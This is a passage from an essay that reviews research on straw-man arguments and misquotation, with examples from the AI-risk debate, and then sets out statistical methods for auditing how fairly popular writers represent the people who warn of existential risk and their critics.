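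Most of the 46 studies covered research articles. Few covered editorials, the part of a medical journal most like a newspaper column. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of advertisements and websites.

The error rate in medicine includes honest mistakes, so even there it doesn't measure dishonesty. Baethge and Jergas, who have worked as editors, say that mistakes happen easily under time pressure, and that an author may revise a sentence and forget to change the reference. They add that a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. But in an earlier study by Baethge, only 5 per cent of the wrong quotations were of negligible importance to the paper's message, while 74 per cent were of intermediate importance and 21 per cent were highly important.

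### Whether a straw man wins the argument

A straw man could persuade readers that the critic is right, or it could give them a false idea of what the opponent thinks. The experimental results differ for these two effects.

In 2009, Bizer, Kozak and Holterman ran one of the first experiments on whether straw men persuade people. According to *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026), they asked participants to read a statement from each of two invented candidates for public office and then choose between them. In some versions, one of the statements contained a straw man. They told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one.

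The straw man made no difference for the participants as a whole. It helped the candidate who used it only when the election was in the distant state and so mattered little to the reader. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. Bizer and colleagues concluded that a straw man is more persuasive when people aren't reading carefully. If they are right, a straw man is likely to work well in a column about a danger that seems remote, because many readers will be skimming.

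Younis then tested whether a straw man hurts the person who uses it. In three experiments with 200 people each, participants read six short dialogues about where to give money. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated A's arguments accurately, restated them inaccurately or didn't restate them at all, and then gave an argument for another charity. B's own argument was the same in all three versions. Each experiment measured a different outcome on a seven-point scale.

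| Outcome | Distorted compared with accurate | Distorted compared with no restatement |
|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy B seemed | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| How reasonable B's reply seemed | −0.74 | −0.67 |
| How persuasive B was | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The distortion made B look worse but did not make B's argument less persuasive. Younis suggests that participants judged B's manners separately from B's case. Restating A's arguments accurately gave B no advantage over not restating them at all. However, B never tried to refute those arguments, and earlier research had found that speakers gain credibility when they both restate and refute opposing arguments.

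The penalty may be smaller in real life. Younis's participants read A's words immediately before B's version, so they could compare the two. Someone reading a column about Bostrom usually has only the column. In the main experiments, Younis didn't measure whether participants noticed the distortion, so the results can't show what happens when nobody notices. Charities are also a calm subject, and readers who already dislike "doomers" may be more forgiving of a critic who misreports them.

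### Whether readers come to believe the distortion

The largest experiment is about political parties. Somer-Topcu and Tavits (2020), in *Message Distortion as a Campaign Strategy*, surveyed 9,562 people in Britain in September and October 2019. They showed one group no message, a second group a moderate statement from the Conservatives or Labour about that party's policy, and a third group the same statement followed by a rival's harsher description of that policy. Everyone then placed the party on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher numbers mean less concern for the environment or more opposition to immigration. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

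| Party and issue | No message | Party's own statement | Own statement and rival's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, environment | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Conservatives, immigration | 6.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Labour, environment | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Labour, immigration | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

In every row, the rival's description made the party seem 0.6 to 1.4 points more extreme, even though readers had the party's own words in front of them. The description affected the party's supporters as well as its opponents.

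The Conservative rows also show how easily a correction can be undone. People who read the party's own statement thought the party more moderate than people who read nothing did. The rival's description then removed most of that difference on the environment and about half of it on immigration. Something similar could happen to a reader who learns from Bostrom's book that the machine in his argument needs no malice, and then reads a column about hateful robots.

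Somer-Topcu and Tavits count any description that conflicts with a party's own message as a distortion. In one of their examples, the Conservatives promise to welcome skilled migrants, and the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn answers that their policies led to the deportation of British citizens. He was attacking the party's record, and readers who moved towards his view may have become better informed. Parties describe themselves favourably, and people who warn of existential risk can do the same. The experiment is good evidence that an opponent's description changes what people think a party stands for, but it doesn't show that a false description works as well as a true one.

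Somer-Topcu and Tavits also compared newspaper coverage with voter surveys for 17 elections in nine European countries. They placed each party on a left-right scale from −1 to +1, once by its own statements and once by its main rival's statements about it. When the two placements were close, voters' idea of the party tended to match what it said about itself. When the placements were about 0.3 or more apart, the match was no longer statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it rests on only 34 cases (two parties in each election) and something other than the rival's statements may have confused the voters.

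In a much smaller study of memory, reported in *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) showed 20 left-leaning volunteers a series of political exchanges in which the second speaker often responded to an exaggerated version of the first speaker's claim. For example, the first speaker says we should do more to help refugees, and the second objects to letting in "anyone and everyone". Other straw men changed "some" to "everyone" or "sometimes" to "always", much as a careless critic changes "possible" to "certain". The volunteers then answered a yes-or-no question about what the first speaker had said. They made more mistakes when the question used the straw man's wording than when it used the original wording.

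This might mean that the straw man had started to replace the original claim in the volunteers' memories. But the right answer to a question in the straw man's wording was presumably "no", so a tendency to press "yes" when unsure would have produced the same result. Seremeta and colleagues tested only 20 people, recruited through friends and acquaintances, so the study is at most a reason to run a bigger one.

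### How easily people notice

Some straw men are harder to notice than others. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) ran three experiments in French on what makes a straw man acceptable to readers. They took low acceptability as a sign that readers had sensed something wrong. Readers found a straw man more acceptable when it attacked the speaker's argument than when it attacked the conclusion. It was also more acceptable when its two arguments simply appeared side by side than when *puisque* ("since") joined them. In the third experiment, a straw man was more acceptable when it echoed what the speaker had said outright than when it echoed something only implied.

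If the first French result carries over to the AI debate, more readers will miss a changed argument than a changed conclusion. "Warners say AI could kill us because it will come to hate us" gets the warners' conclusion right but replaces their argument for it. "Warners say AI is certain to kill us" changes the conclusion. A reader who checks only whether the critic has stated the conclusion fairly won't notice the first misrepresentation.

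People are better at spotting misrepresentation when they can see the original. Before the main experiments, Younis asked 81 people to rate how accurately speaker B had represented speaker A, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the distorted versions an average of 2.5. The accurate versions averaged 4.9, less than a point above the middle of the scale, so readers may be rather hard on fair summaries.

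Specialists disagree about how hard quotation errors are to catch. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, a 2024 paper on detecting them with software, describes them as difficult for humans to detect, while Baethge and Jergas say that double-checking a quotation is often straightforward. Both can be right, because an error is hard to spot while reading but much easier to confirm with the source open.

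Software that compared passages with their sources could save a great deal of work, but a person would still have to check every passage it flagged before anyone published the finding. Suppose a program catches 90 per cent of serious distortions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other passages (both figures are invented). If 8 per cent of passages are seriously distorted, as in medicine, then 1,000 passages contain 80 serious distortions, and the program catches 72 of them. It also wrongly flags 92 of the other 920 passages, so more than half of its 164 flags are false.

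### Designing an audit

An audit of popular writing on catastrophic risk would be tedious but not especially difficult. The auditors would first have to define which articles to cover, such as every article from 2025 and 2026 in twenty named newspapers and magazines that reports somebody's view of a possible global catastrophe. They should choose the outlets before reading anything, or they will be tempted to add a magazine they remember as being bad. Books need a separate sample, because one book can contain as many relevant passages as a year of columns.

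Auditors would then draw articles at random. The newspaper study by Somer-Topcu and Tavits is a useful model. For each election, coders read one left-leaning and one right-leaning paper, and took every front-page article about the election and a random 5 per cent of the rest. Auditors who copied this would have to give front-page articles less weight when calculating the overall rate, because the sample would overrepresent them.

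The number of passages depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a share *p* that the auditors want to measure to within a margin *d*, with 95 per cent confidence, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

A checker who expects a misrepresentation rate of about 17 per cent, as in medicine, and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence needs about 217 passages (3.84 × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.0025). If the true rate were near 50 per cent, the same precision would require about 385.

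The formula applies only if the passages are independent, which passages from the same article aren't, because a writer who misunderstands Bostrom in one paragraph will probably misunderstand him in the next. The simplest solution is to choose one passage at random from each article. If the auditors took four from each instead, and errors within an article had a correlation of 0.3 (again an invented figure), they would need 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many passages, or about 412.

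The sample has to include warners describing critics as well as critics describing warners. Otherwise a high error rate among critics would not show whether they misrepresent the other side more often than warners do. Comparing the two sides takes more passages than measuring one, because each side's figure has its own margin of error. With 217 passages from each side and error rates around 17 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

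I would also check how writers describe people they agree with. Someone who warns about existential risk may also summarise Bostrom badly in a single sentence. If writers misreport their allies as often as their opponents, the errors come mostly from haste and lack of space. A much higher rate for opponents would be some evidence of unfairness.

These friendly summaries would also help to hide each author's side from the coders, the people who judge the passages. An assistant could remove the byline, headline and outlet name, and reduce each passage to the claim it attributes to someone, such as "Bostrom thinks that AI will certainly destroy humanity". A coder would then compare that claim with Bostrom's text without knowing whether a supporter or an opponent wrote the passage. The assistant must keep every "could" and "might", and a second assistant should check this. Some passages will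 still reveal the author's side, so the coders should guess it each time, and the auditors should report how often they were right.

For each passage, the coders would choose between "accurate", "minor error", "major error" and "no source found". The results should report "no source found" separately, because leaving it out would reward writers who attack unnamed opponents, and counting it as distortion would punish writers whose sources are hard to find. The coders should then read the full passage and record whether the objection still works against the real claim. By then they will know which side the author is on, so they should not change their first answer.

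At least two coders should judge each passage independently, because fairness is partly a matter of judgement. For example, two coders might each mark 30 of 100 passages as distorted and give the same verdict on 80 of the 100.

| | Second coder: distorted | Second coder: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: distorted | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: faithful | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

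Agreement on 80 per cent sounds good, but the coders would often agree even if they were guessing. Two people who each marked 30 per cent of the passages at random would both say "distorted" 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time and both say "faithful" 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time, which makes 0.58 in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

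A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Baethge and Jergas found an average kappa of 0.73 across the seven medical studies that reported it. With the same totals, the two coders would have to agree on about 89 passages to match that average.

In this example, the auditors could report that 20 per cent of the passages are distorted if both coders have to say so, or 40 per cent if one is enough. They should choose the rule before they start, train the coders on passages outside the sample, and let a third person settle disagreements. They should also publish the passages, so that people who warn of existential risk and their critics can check the coders' verdicts against the original texts.
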